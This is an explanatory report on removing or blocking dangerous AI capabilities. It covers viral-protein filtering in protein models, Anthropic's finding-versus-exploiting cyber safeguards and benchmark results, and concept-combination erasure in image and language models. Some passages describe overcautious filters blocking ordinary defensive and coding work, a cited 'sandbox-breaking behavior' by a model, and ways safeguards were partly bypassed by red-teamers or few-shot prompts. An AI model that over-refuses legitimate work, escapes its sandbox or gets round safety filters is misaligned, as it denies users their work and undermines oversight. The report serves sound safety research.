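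In the largest model trained without viral proteins, over three quarters of the loss in guessing amino acids came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had become worse. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering. Filtering would remove more from a better model, so these results may understate its effect on newer designs. The results may also not apply to newer designs, because the researchers tested only one design and trained each model only once.

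The effect could also be larger with longer training. The researchers stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000. At the two largest model sizes, the gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped.

The tests also measure skill with viral proteins, which is a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how a change in these scores translates into biological risk, so a loss of 0.124 in correlation might make misuse much harder or make little difference.

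The performance lost to filtering could also be restored for at most about 80 US dollars of computing, even in the largest models. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective at weakening selected capabilities but is not a robust safeguard on its own.

### How broadly to draw the removed component

The four nested filters let a developer compare the effects of narrower and broader exclusions. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses lowered the typical probability the model assigned to the correct viral amino acid by about 10%. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and lowered it by about 15%. The narrowest filter therefore achieves most of the effect at this size, partly because the virus family that dominates the results infects humans, so all four filters remove it.

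A broader filter matters more in larger models. Adding the non-viral relatives to the filter made no clear difference at the two smallest sizes, but at 3 billion parameters it lowered the typical probability by about another 8%. Larger models are presumably better at learning about viruses from proteins that only resemble viral ones. The researchers did not train models with the two narrower filters at this size, so nobody knows how much of the effect those filters would keep.

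The narrower filters also had little effect on viruses that stayed in the data. At 650 million parameters, the loss was mostly confined to the removed families, and the clearest exceptions were families with too few test proteins for a reliable estimate. A developer who wants to exclude only the most dangerous viruses can therefore keep the model useful for researchers who work on other viruses, but has to know in advance which families to exclude, because removing some dangerous viruses does not make a model worse at the rest.

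The result is encouraging for Evo 2, which depends on the same separation. Keeping bacteriophages in the protein models' training data did not make up for the missing human viruses. This is only indirect support, because Evo 2 is much larger and learns from DNA, but it agrees with the chance-level results that Evo 2's testers got.

Users who never work on viruses seem to have no reason to prefer a narrow filter, since even the broadest one barely changed how well the models guessed amino acids in other proteins. Broader filters are worse for virologists. ESM3-open's filter removes bacteriophages, which may have medical uses and do not infect people, but a filter limited to human viruses would leave in animal viruses that might later infect people. Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which avoids both problems and looks like the most sensible of the published options for a general-purpose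 model.

### Vaccines and treatments

The main objection to removing knowledge of viruses is that the people who fight them need it. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* describes how AI helped forecast which variants would dominate during the last pandemic. Tools that predict the structures of viral proteins can also help researchers understand infection and immunity, and AI may help them choose vaccine targets and antiviral drugs to test. The society adds that researchers still need to check such predictions in the laboratory.

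ESM3's developers give some of the best examples. Biohub reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to look for dangerous variants of the COVID-19 virus, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other researchers used ESM models to improve antibodies that neutralise viruses. A model filtered like ESM3-open would presumably have been a worse starting point for at least the variant work, because the filter most weakened the ability to predict what a mutation does to a viral protein, which people tracking a new variant want.

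This is a stronger objection than the complaints about Stable Diffusion, because vaccines protect everybody. A forecast of which mutations help a virus escape immunity is also useful both to a vaccine designer and to someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose that governments control access to the most dangerous data instead of leaving each developer to decide what to filter. Their scheme has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, and the rules become stricter as the data bear more directly on what makes a virus dangerous to people. Two of the group, Maiwald and Crook, also worked on the filtering study.

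Legitimate researchers could still use the restricted data. For the most sensitive material, they would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only results that had passed a check, as some medical researchers already do with patient records. Governments would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly matters most.

This answers the objection better than filtering an open model. Filtering takes the ability away from every user of that model, including a vaccine laboratory, unless the developer also offers trusted users a separate version. Access rules can differ by user, and officials can relax them in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controls on data would make it safer to release models openly, which would benefit the rest of biology. However, virologists would have to prove who they are and work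 under supervision, and some would probably give up or wait months for permission.

More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling data at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety principles for genetic engineering. The proposal is also supported by the finding that models need data from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, which suggests that withholding the data would prevent them from gaining the skill. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict how well viruses function from genetic sequences alone. They say they would have to revise the levels if models generalise well from such limited data.

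The larger gap is that the proposal concerns newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall dangerous data once it is on the open web, and Maiwald and colleagues say that most data relevant to protein models is already public.

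## Cyber models: keep finding flaws and withhold exploiting them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that someone could abuse, and an *exploit* is a working way to abuse it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating skill at finding vulnerabilities with skill at developing exploits. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, because a programmer who knows where a flaw is can usually fix it. Attackers need both skills, since a flaw does no damage until someone exploits it.

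Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its public policy around the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. By late 2026 it let anyone use its leading public models to search source code for flaws, but blocked requests to write exploits unless the user had been vetted. As in biology, the developer keeps the skill that more people need. However, a developer of biology models can look up which proteins come from viruses, while no comparable labels identify the training data that teaches a model to exploit flaws.

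### Why exploiting is the skill to withhold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July, describes finding bugs as a core part of developing secure software. If a model helps engineers and hobbyists find flaws in their own code, fewer flaws reach the public. Anthropic designs its filters to block tasks that involve skills it considers more useful to attackers than to defenders, such as writing exploits.

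Attackers can also use the many flaws that researchers publish, because many organisations are slow to install the fixes. A model that could write exploits could therefore help them even if it couldn't find flaws. If a model can find flaws but not exploit them, attackers still have to do the hard work of writing the exploit, and the software's owner has the same chance to find the flaw and fix it first.

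Even completely removing one component would protect less in cybersecurity than in image generation, because an attacker does not have to get both components from the model. Someone who already knows how to write exploits only needs the model to find the flaw. Withholding exploits therefore does most to stop people with little skill.

### Objections to dividing there

Defenders sometimes need exploits too. A search can turn up a long list of suspected flaws, and a working exploit shows which are real and urgent. MindFort, a security company, points out that Opus 5 under its standard restrictions cannot attack a live application, so it cannot confirm that a flaw is exploitable. MindFort has a commercial interest in the question, but Anthropic evidently agrees that defenders need this ability, since it lets approved defenders use Opus 5 to verify vulnerabilities.

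Finding flaws and exploiting them may also be impossible to separate because the two skills overlap so much. If both grow out of general skill at coding and reasoning, a developer who improves a model's programming will also make it better at exploiting flaws, even without meaning to. Anthropic's 2026 models partly test this.

### Reducing a skill, not training it, and blocking its use

Anthropic came closest to removal with Opus 4.7. ITPro reported that the company had tried to reduce the model's cybersecurity performance during training, and its commentator could not remember another developer deliberately weakening a frontier model. The same commentator warned that hiding a capability behind refusals never guarantees that attackers can't reach it. A real reduction in skill would not have that weakness, but nobody can tell how large the reduction was without a normally trained copy of Opus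 4.7 for comparison.

Anthropic attempted less with the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Leaving out this training doesn't reduce an existing skill. It is also much weaker than data filtering, because a model trained on large amounts of public text and code presumably still learns from a lot of writing about software flaws. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests.

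Blocking leaves the skill in the model and tries to stop people from using it. Opus 5 has a two-stage filter. A probe, a simple detector, monitors the model's internal signals in every conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. The filter lets users search source code for flaws, but it blocks writing exploits and penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

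The filter also blocks some searches for flaws, namely those in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic's reason is that such searches are more often an attacker's technique, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for them. In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review of the system card, thezvi observes that the rule favours those who share only compiled programs. Anyone, including an attacker, can use Opus 5 to search open-source software, but outsiders cannot use it to search a product whose source code is secret. This protects the product from some attackers but also stops customers from using Opus 5 to check what they have bought.

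### How well Opus 5 finds and exploits flaws

Anthropic ran its main cyber tests with the safeguards switched off, so the results measure the model's skill rather than what an ordinary user can get from it. It compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that it offers only to vetted organisations.

The test that best separates the two skills is one Anthropic built from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously testing open-source software. The model gets a starting point in a program and has to find a flaw and develop an exploit for it, with no hint about where to look. There are about 830 starting points from 228 projects. Scores range from 0.2 for making the program crash to 1.0 for taking control of it. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the starting points, almost the same as Mythos 5, but reached the top score on only 4, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

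| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 comes much closer to Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model can earn up to 16 points on each flaw for progress towards a complete exploit. When the testers prompted models that stopped early to keep trying, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 points and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. Opus 5 produced three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, but less than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz. The two models produced only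 17 complete exploits in total on OSS-Fuzz, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The Firefox test has larger numbers, and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, against 90.0% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes this as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws. This reading is questionable because the testers gave the models crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found, so partial progress here is an early stage of exploiting a flaw. The test environment also lacked some of the browser's protections, so a success does not mean that the model could have attacked an ordinary copy of Firefox.

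#### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found much less difference between the models. On an office network with weak security, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. No model has completed the attack on a similar network with basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 did not complete an attack but averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

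The institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security if it already has access to them, and that Mythos 5 is similarly capable. The simulated networks had common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Attacking them may require less original exploit writing than attacking a modern browser. If so, a model could do serious damage even if it is poor at the skill OSS-Fuzz measures.

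These networks were small and nobody was defending them, so the results probably overstate how well the models would do against a well-run company. CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the security firm Irregular, includes monitoring that responds to the attacker. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges, and Mythos 5 kept a clear lead.

### Did the training choice hold back exploiting?

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploiting flaws as deliberate. But Mythos 5 is the more capable model overall, and exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, so Mythos 5 could pull ahead on exploits even if neither model had any cyber training. The gap therefore doesn't establish that leaving out cyber training held back exploiting while letting the ability to find flaws improve.

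To isolate the effect of training on cyber tasks, Anthropic would have to train Opus 5 once with them and once without, keeping everything else the same. Maiwald and colleagues did this for protein models, training otherwise identical models with and without data from viruses. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

The existing results don't settle whether Opus 5's weakness at exploits is specific or part of a general shortfall. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability, which suggests the weakness is at least partly specific. But thezvi notes that on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 was strong when the models had two hours and fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 may just be better at long tasks of any kind.

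Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet from the first model to the second, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on the Firefox test. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model found a flaw roughly doubled. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model becoming more capable in general. This is good evidence that finding flaws and exploiting them share a common source, and that developers can't rely on leaving out cyber training to stop either skill from growing.

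### One model in two forms

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement lets the company keep exploits from the public without weakening the model for defenders. Because the underlying model is the same, any difference between what Fable and Mythos will do comes from the safeguards, which makes their effect much easier to measure than the effect of a training choice.

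The benefit to vetted defenders can be large. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the latest Mythos roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for vulnerabilities. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

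According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic initially designed the cyber filter on Fable 5, the public version, to block offensive work in general, including both finding and exploiting flaws. When the filter caught a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user got a notice about the switch.

Defenders soon complained. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that a researcher from SANS, a security training organisation, found that the filters sent ordinary defensive work, such as incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Box explained that the filter detects a security task but not that the user is a defender. The filters also affected programmers. thezvi reports that they triggered at a rate of 42% on FrontierBench, a software engineering test, before Opus 5 reduced the rate to 5%.

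Anthropic responded by narrowing the filters. It expected those on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, mainly because the Opus 5 filters allow searches of source code. Anthropic then allowed these searches on Fable 5.1 too. Pogorelec reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% in early tests of Fable 5.2, which followed in November.

These changes do not seem to have made the filters much easier to defeat. Opus 5's filters caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's did. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test the filters, spent about 100 hours on a set of prohibited tasks and completed one. Two other firms completed none. Anthropic paid for or arranged these tests, but they are more informative than a count of blocked requests.

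Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) concedes that the safeguards on its public models still "block most cyber work". Under the expanded programme, security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Much of the decision to allow a request then depends on who the user is rather than what they ask for.

Releasing the model in two forms, with safeguards on Fable, was evidently not enough to satisfy everyone in government either. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

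### What the newer models do

Opus 5's weakness at exploits did not last in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Mythos 5.1 had produced complete exploits in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test, against 52.4% for Opus 5. So only two months after Opus 5, Anthropic had a general-use model that was at least as good at exploiting as its recent restricted one.

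Anthropic therefore relies on blocking for Opus 5.5. It enforces the same policy as on Opus 5 but has temporarily made the filters more cautious, so they raise more false alarms. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes these filters as the safeguards Anthropic developed for its most capable models.

The model's own refusals would be a poor substitute. Anthropic (2026) gave its models 61 prohibited cyber requests, ten times each, without the extra safeguards it adds in its products. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%, so even the better model let through more than one request in ten.

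Cheaper models now need filters too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the first model in its mid-priced line to have limits that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. One would expect this if cyber skill comes from general ability, because each new generation of smaller models can do what only the largest could do before.

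The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keeps the earlier arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In one test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Published flaws are convenient for testing because the answers are known, but a model may remember some of them from its training data.

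Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic may have kept the older model for cyber requests because it is much worse at writing exploits. If so, the company is making use of a model with weak cyber skills, although it could not keep its later models weak. The filter does not need to sort requests perfectly, because the model that answers the blocked ones is less dangerous.

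Developers of open-weight models cannot copy this arrangement, because it depends on a filter. They would have to reduce the skill itself or avoid training it, and the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that avoiding cyber training would not delay the skill for long.

OpenAI has also restricted access by user, but with a specialised cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Le Monde Informatique's *Face à Mythos 5, OpenAI lance une version enrichie de GPT-5.5-Cyber* reported in June 2026 that the full version was still available only to a limited group. A separate model lets a developer improve cyber skills for defenders without deliberately adding them to the model everyone else uses. But if those skills also come from general ability, as they seem to in Anthropic's models, the general model will need filters anyway.

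## Blocking only the combination

Removing a component also limits people who use it harmlessly. An image model that cannot depict children cannot illustrate a school book, and a biology model that knows little about viruses is a poor starting point for vaccine research. Since the harm comes only from combining the two components, a developer who could block just the combination would stop the misuse without affecting other work.

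This argument is strongest for child sexual abuse material, because that combination has no legitimate use. In biology and cybersecurity, honest users sometimes need the combination. A vaccine designer wants a model that applies general biology to viruses, and a company that hires someone to test its defences wants them to find flaws and exploit them. Blocking the combination would stop these people too, so it does more harm in those fields than it first appears to.

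Deleting the harmful combination from the training data doesn't block it, because models can combine concepts they have only seen separately. Researchers have mostly tried to change the trained model instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, still listed blocking only the combination as an open problem in July 2026. It gives children's medical images as an example where the concepts are hard to separate.

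### Concept combination erasing

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) named this task in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* and, as far as they know, were the first to define it. Their main example is underage drinking. Kids, drinking and wine are each harmless to draw, but many companies would not want their model to draw kids drinking wine.

A concept here is an object, an attribute or a style in an image. A combination *m* joins several concepts in one image, written *m* = *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₖ. A theme is the image's category, so "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" are different combinations with the same theme. The task is to change the model's parameters to make it much less likely to produce images of the target theme, while keeping it nearly as good at producing images of every other theme.

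A method fails this definition if it blocks "kids drink wine" but still lets the model draw boys drinking beer, since that belongs to the same theme. It also fails if the model can no longer draw wine on a dinner table, since that damages another theme. The definition is weaker than removal because it requires only that the model's ability be greatly reduced, not eliminated.

The same difficulty arises with copyrighted characters. Nie and colleagues point out that a model that has unlearned the name "Superman" may still draw someone very like him when a user asks for a man in blue tights and a red cape. *Pristine Models* similarly aims to suppress Batman's recognisable combination of mask, cape and suit while leaving each feature available. It tries to keep the unwanted knowledge in a separate branch that the developer can detach. This requires the developer to know the restricted concepts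 before training begins, whereas Nie and colleagues start from a finished model.

### How CoGFD works

Nie and colleagues' method, CoGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling), lists many phrasings of one theme and then retrains the model on them.

Two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, make the list. One copy, the generator, starts from one combination, such as "kids drink wine". It splits the combination into parts (kid, drink, wine), then adds phrasings with the same meaning, such as "children consume wine", and related ones, such as "juvenile consumes alcoholic drink". It also expands each part, for example from "kid" to "toddler" and "adolescent".

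The other copy, the reviewer, checks the results. In the underage drinking example, the generator had included "youth drinks beverage", which would cover a teenager drinking milk, so the entry was changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" after the review. The two copies continue until the reviewer finds no more errors. The method then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process from there.

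At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture and removes some of it. The early steps determine the main shapes and which things appear together, and the later ones add detail, so CoGFD retrains the model on the early steps. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For a request *p*, let *D*(*p*) be the total squared difference between their noise predictions over the early steps. If *D*(*p*) is zero, the two models behave identically on that request during those steps.

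For a combination *m* with parts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the training then minimises

*L* = *α* · exp(−*D*(*m*)) + (1 − *α*) · exp(*D*(*c*₁) + … + *D*(*c*ₖ)).

The term with *D*(*m*) penalises the combination, because it shrinks as the model moves away from what the original would have drawn. The term with *D*(*c*₁) to *D*(*c*ₖ) protects the components, because it grows if the model draws any of them differently. Nie and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, which gives the protection nine times the weight of the penalty.

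The exponentials further strengthen the protection. The combination term can't fall below zero, so it shrinks little with further changes once the model already draws something clearly different. The protection term has no upper limit, so the penalty for damaging the components grows quickly. The formula doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the combination.

### What CoGFD achieved

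Nie and colleagues tested CoGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an earlier version than the ones Stability AI filtered, and compared it with five existing methods of concept erasure. For the harmful themes they built a collection of ten:

- underage drinking, smoking, driving, labour and use of weapons
- drinking and driving
- weapons in schools
- smoking during pregnancy
- Muslims with pork, and Muslims drinking alcohol

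Each theme has 100 combinations, which ChatGPT wrote and people checked. The researchers gave each method one combination per theme, then tested the retrained model by generating five images for each of the other 99, or 495 images per theme. People judged whether the images showed the theme. On all ten themes, CoGFD produced the fewest images that showed the theme.

This is encouraging, because a user is unlikely to choose the exact words the developer trained on. But the comparison was partly a test of which method had the longer list, because CoGFD expanded its one example into many while the other methods worked from the example alone. The researchers did not try giving the other methods the expanded list. OpenAI's models also wrote both CoGFD's list and the test phrasings, so the two may resemble each other more than either resembles what real users would write.

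None of the ten themes is sexual, so the results provide little direct evidence about the pair of components that matters most for image models. The themes involving Muslims also show that people can disagree about what to block. A picture of a Muslim with a glass of wine may offend some people, but it depicts something lawful that some Muslims do.

#### Similarity scores

The researchers took a finer measurement with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They tested combinations of an object and a painting style rather than the harmful themes. CoGFD lowered the average score for the erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, more than six times the drop for the single concepts, which went from 31.4 to 29.8.

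Variations on the method suggest that both stages contribute. When the researchers left out the phrasings with the same meaning, the score for combinations fell only to 27.7. When they stopped splitting combinations into parts, that score still fell to 20.8, but the score for single concepts fell to 25.0. The choice of early steps also mattered, since retraining only on the last quarter of the drawing process left the score for combinations at 31.0, barely below the original.

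#### Erasing a combination by destroying a component

A method can easily block a combination by ruining one of its components, so Nie and colleagues tested for this separately. For each of 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, they retrained the model until an automatic classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased combination. They then asked the model for the same object in other styles and for other objects in the same style. The table shows how often the classifier recognised what it should have.

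| Model | Same object, other styles: object recognised | Same style, other objects: style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods tend to erase a combination by removing one of the concepts in it. SalUn mostly kept the objects and lost the styles, while FMN did better with styles than with objects. ESD badly damaged both. In one example, the researchers erased cats in a sketch style. After retraining with any of the five earlier methods, the model could not draw sketches of anything. After retraining with CoGFD, it could still draw sketches and cats separately.

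A developer who uses one of these earlier methods to block a combination may therefore remove a component by accident. That could still prevent the harm, but the developer would not have chosen which component to lose and might not notice the loss without testing for it.

CoGFD also weakened the components. Their scores fell along with the combination's during retraining, with a correlation of about 82%, compared with 88% to 99% for the other methods the researchers tested. The loss was small, but CoGFD removed only one combination from each model. A developer who wants to block dozens of themes would have to repeat the process, and nobody knows how the small losses would add up.

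*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) gives some reason to expect worse results as the number of erasures grows, although it concerns single concepts rather than combinations. Its method scored 96.2% on average when it erased each of five concepts alone, but 83.9% when it erased all five from the same model.

### Phrasings that nobody listed

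Nie and colleagues acknowledge that no established list of high-risk combinations exists, and a complete one is probably impossible. If English had, say, 20 common ways to describe a young person, 20 alcoholic drinks and five ways to describe drinking, there would be 2,000 phrasings before anyone added a setting, used another language or only implied the person's age. CoGFD does not need all of them, because retraining on some phrasings also affects similar ones, but nobody can tell in advance where this effect stops.

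For single concepts, it stops surprisingly early. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on 79 everyday objects. The prompts described each object with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, including combinations that left out some or all of these details. This gave 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total, with four images generated for each.

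The original model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure, the object still appeared in roughly 23% to 35% of the images, depending on the method. Adding an ordinary adjective, which takes no technical skill or special effort, was sometimes enough to bring the object back. For example, models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew a red bird.

Erasing a broad category worked much worse. After the researchers erased "vehicle", the models still produced vehicles more than 91% of the time when asked for particular kinds, such as cars. Across 11 categories, the average rate was between 81% and 84% for each of the six methods, compared with about 92% before erasure. CoGFD is meant to avoid this problem by listing narrower terms, but its protection then depends on which terms are listed.

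A longer list does not necessarily solve the problem either. Saha and colleagues tried erasing an object together with all 63 of its variants. In their examples, models still drew couches and bear-like objects after having "couch" or "teddy bear" and all its variants erased at once. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, though two methods still left couch-like objects.

The methods also damaged things the researchers wanted to keep. The models drew other objects correctly only about 53% to 67% of the time, and the objects most similar to the erased one were affected most. Details sometimes moved from the erased object to another one. After "bench" was erased, for example, a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The original model made this kind of mistake in about 35% of the images, and the edited models did so in more than half. These errors suggest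 that erasure can disrupt a model's ability to combine the parts of a picture correctly, which it needs for every composed image.

Saha and colleagues erased single objects rather than combinations, and they did not test CoGFD. CoGFD might do better, because it trains on varied phrasings and explicitly protects the components. But each part of a combination can vary, so a combination probably has more unlisted variants than a single object does. Nie and colleagues' test of 99 phrasings is a good start, but it is not evidence that CoGFD would withstand people who look for phrasings it misses.

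Nie and colleagues did not test for that or test CoGFD against relearning. This is a serious omission because they present concept erasure as safer than filters when a model's weights are distributed, and a model that keeps both components still has what it would need to combine them again.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), which uses a child drinking beer as its example, describes CoGFD as a recent method for the problem. The paper proposes an alternative that changes only the parts of the model most responsible for the unwanted concept or combination, which is meant to do less damage to the rest.

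#### Erasing one concept from a composed request

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to remove one unwanted concept from a request that also mentions other things. Despite its title, the paper does not address blocking the combination of two permitted concepts, and it cites CoGFD as the method that handles combinations.

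Their method, HGSS, is still relevant because it tackles the failures that Saha and colleagues found. Before the model starts to draw, HGSS finds the words in the request that refer to the erased concept by looking them up in WordNet, a database of how words are related. If the erased concept is "mammal", for example, it matches "poodle". A separate rule keeps it from treating a baseball bat as an animal. HGSS then subtracts the unwanted concept from the numerical version of the request that the model receives. During the first part of the drawing, it also adjusts the request so that the remaining adjectives stay with the right nouns.

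On Saha and colleagues' test of broad categories, the erased concept came back in 10.0% of cases with HGSS, 29.5% with the method it builds on, and 81% to 84% with the six methods that change the model itself. HGSS's rate varied from 1.6% for animals to 25.5% for indoor objects, many of which have compound names that HGSS treats cautiously. HGSS was weaker at removing an object described with an adjective when the request also named a second object. The erased object still appeared 41.4% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the best of the six other methods.

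Better recognition of what a request refers to would presumably help with combinations too, since much of the difficulty is knowing that two phrasings mean the same thing. However, HGSS does not change the model's parameters, so it does not count as removal in this report. It works more like a filter that rewrites requests, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Hazardous and harmless knowledge in the same field

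A related problem arises with language models. A developer may want a model to explain how a virus causes disease but not how to make it more dangerous, or to help someone repair a software flaw but not exploit it. Like CoGFD, methods that try to separate such knowledge protect what is closely related to the target. But they treat some of the knowledge within a field as hazardous in itself rather than starting from two harmless components, so they don't strictly block a combination.

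Existing unlearning methods are poor at blocking only the harmful combination. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark in which the same concept appears in harmful and harmless settings, tested four methods on four language models. The methods reduced harmful memorised content but had limited success separating the two settings. The results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In one model, encryption was among the easiest concepts to separate and automation among the hardest. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by choosing the best of the tested methods.

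#### Orthogonal boundary unlearning

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to make the separation geometric. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ronchetti ran harmless questions from ConceptGuard through each model and found the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its internal signals. The method then changes the model only along the remaining directions.

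The method multiplies every signal *h* by *P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ, where the columns of the matrix *V* are the protected directions, before the change to the model acts on it. If a signal lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* = 0, so the change does not affect it. In the main version, Ronchetti runs ordinary training in reverse on hazardous cybersecurity text with this restriction in place.

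The guarantee covers only signals within the protected directions, and real questions also contain a small part outside them. In practice, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, still complied with every matching harmless question, while its compliance rate on hazardous requests fell from 17.9% to 1.5%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were still good.

Most of the hazardous knowledge remained. The same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, where guessing would give 25%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. This fits the results for SmolLM3, which almost never refused hazardous requests beforehand and did not start to refuse them afterwards. With Granite, another small model, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but accuracy on a test of general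 knowledge also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

The refusals were also fragile. When the tester put one harmless question and answer before a hazardous request, the retrained Qwen model complied 15.8% of the time. That is still well below the original model's 37.4%, but about ten times the retrained model's rate without the example.

Ronchetti tested relearning by training the Qwen model for 100 steps on hazardous text that the method had not used. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions did not recover, whereas a version retrained without the geometric restriction regained half of its lost accuracy within 30 steps. But the method had removed only about one percentage point of accuracy, so there was little to regain. The test did not measure whether the model became more willing to comply with hazardous requests, the behaviour that had changed most.

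#### Token inoculation

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Its method, token inoculation, trains the model to use that knowledge only when a special marker is present, one that ordinary users cannot supply.

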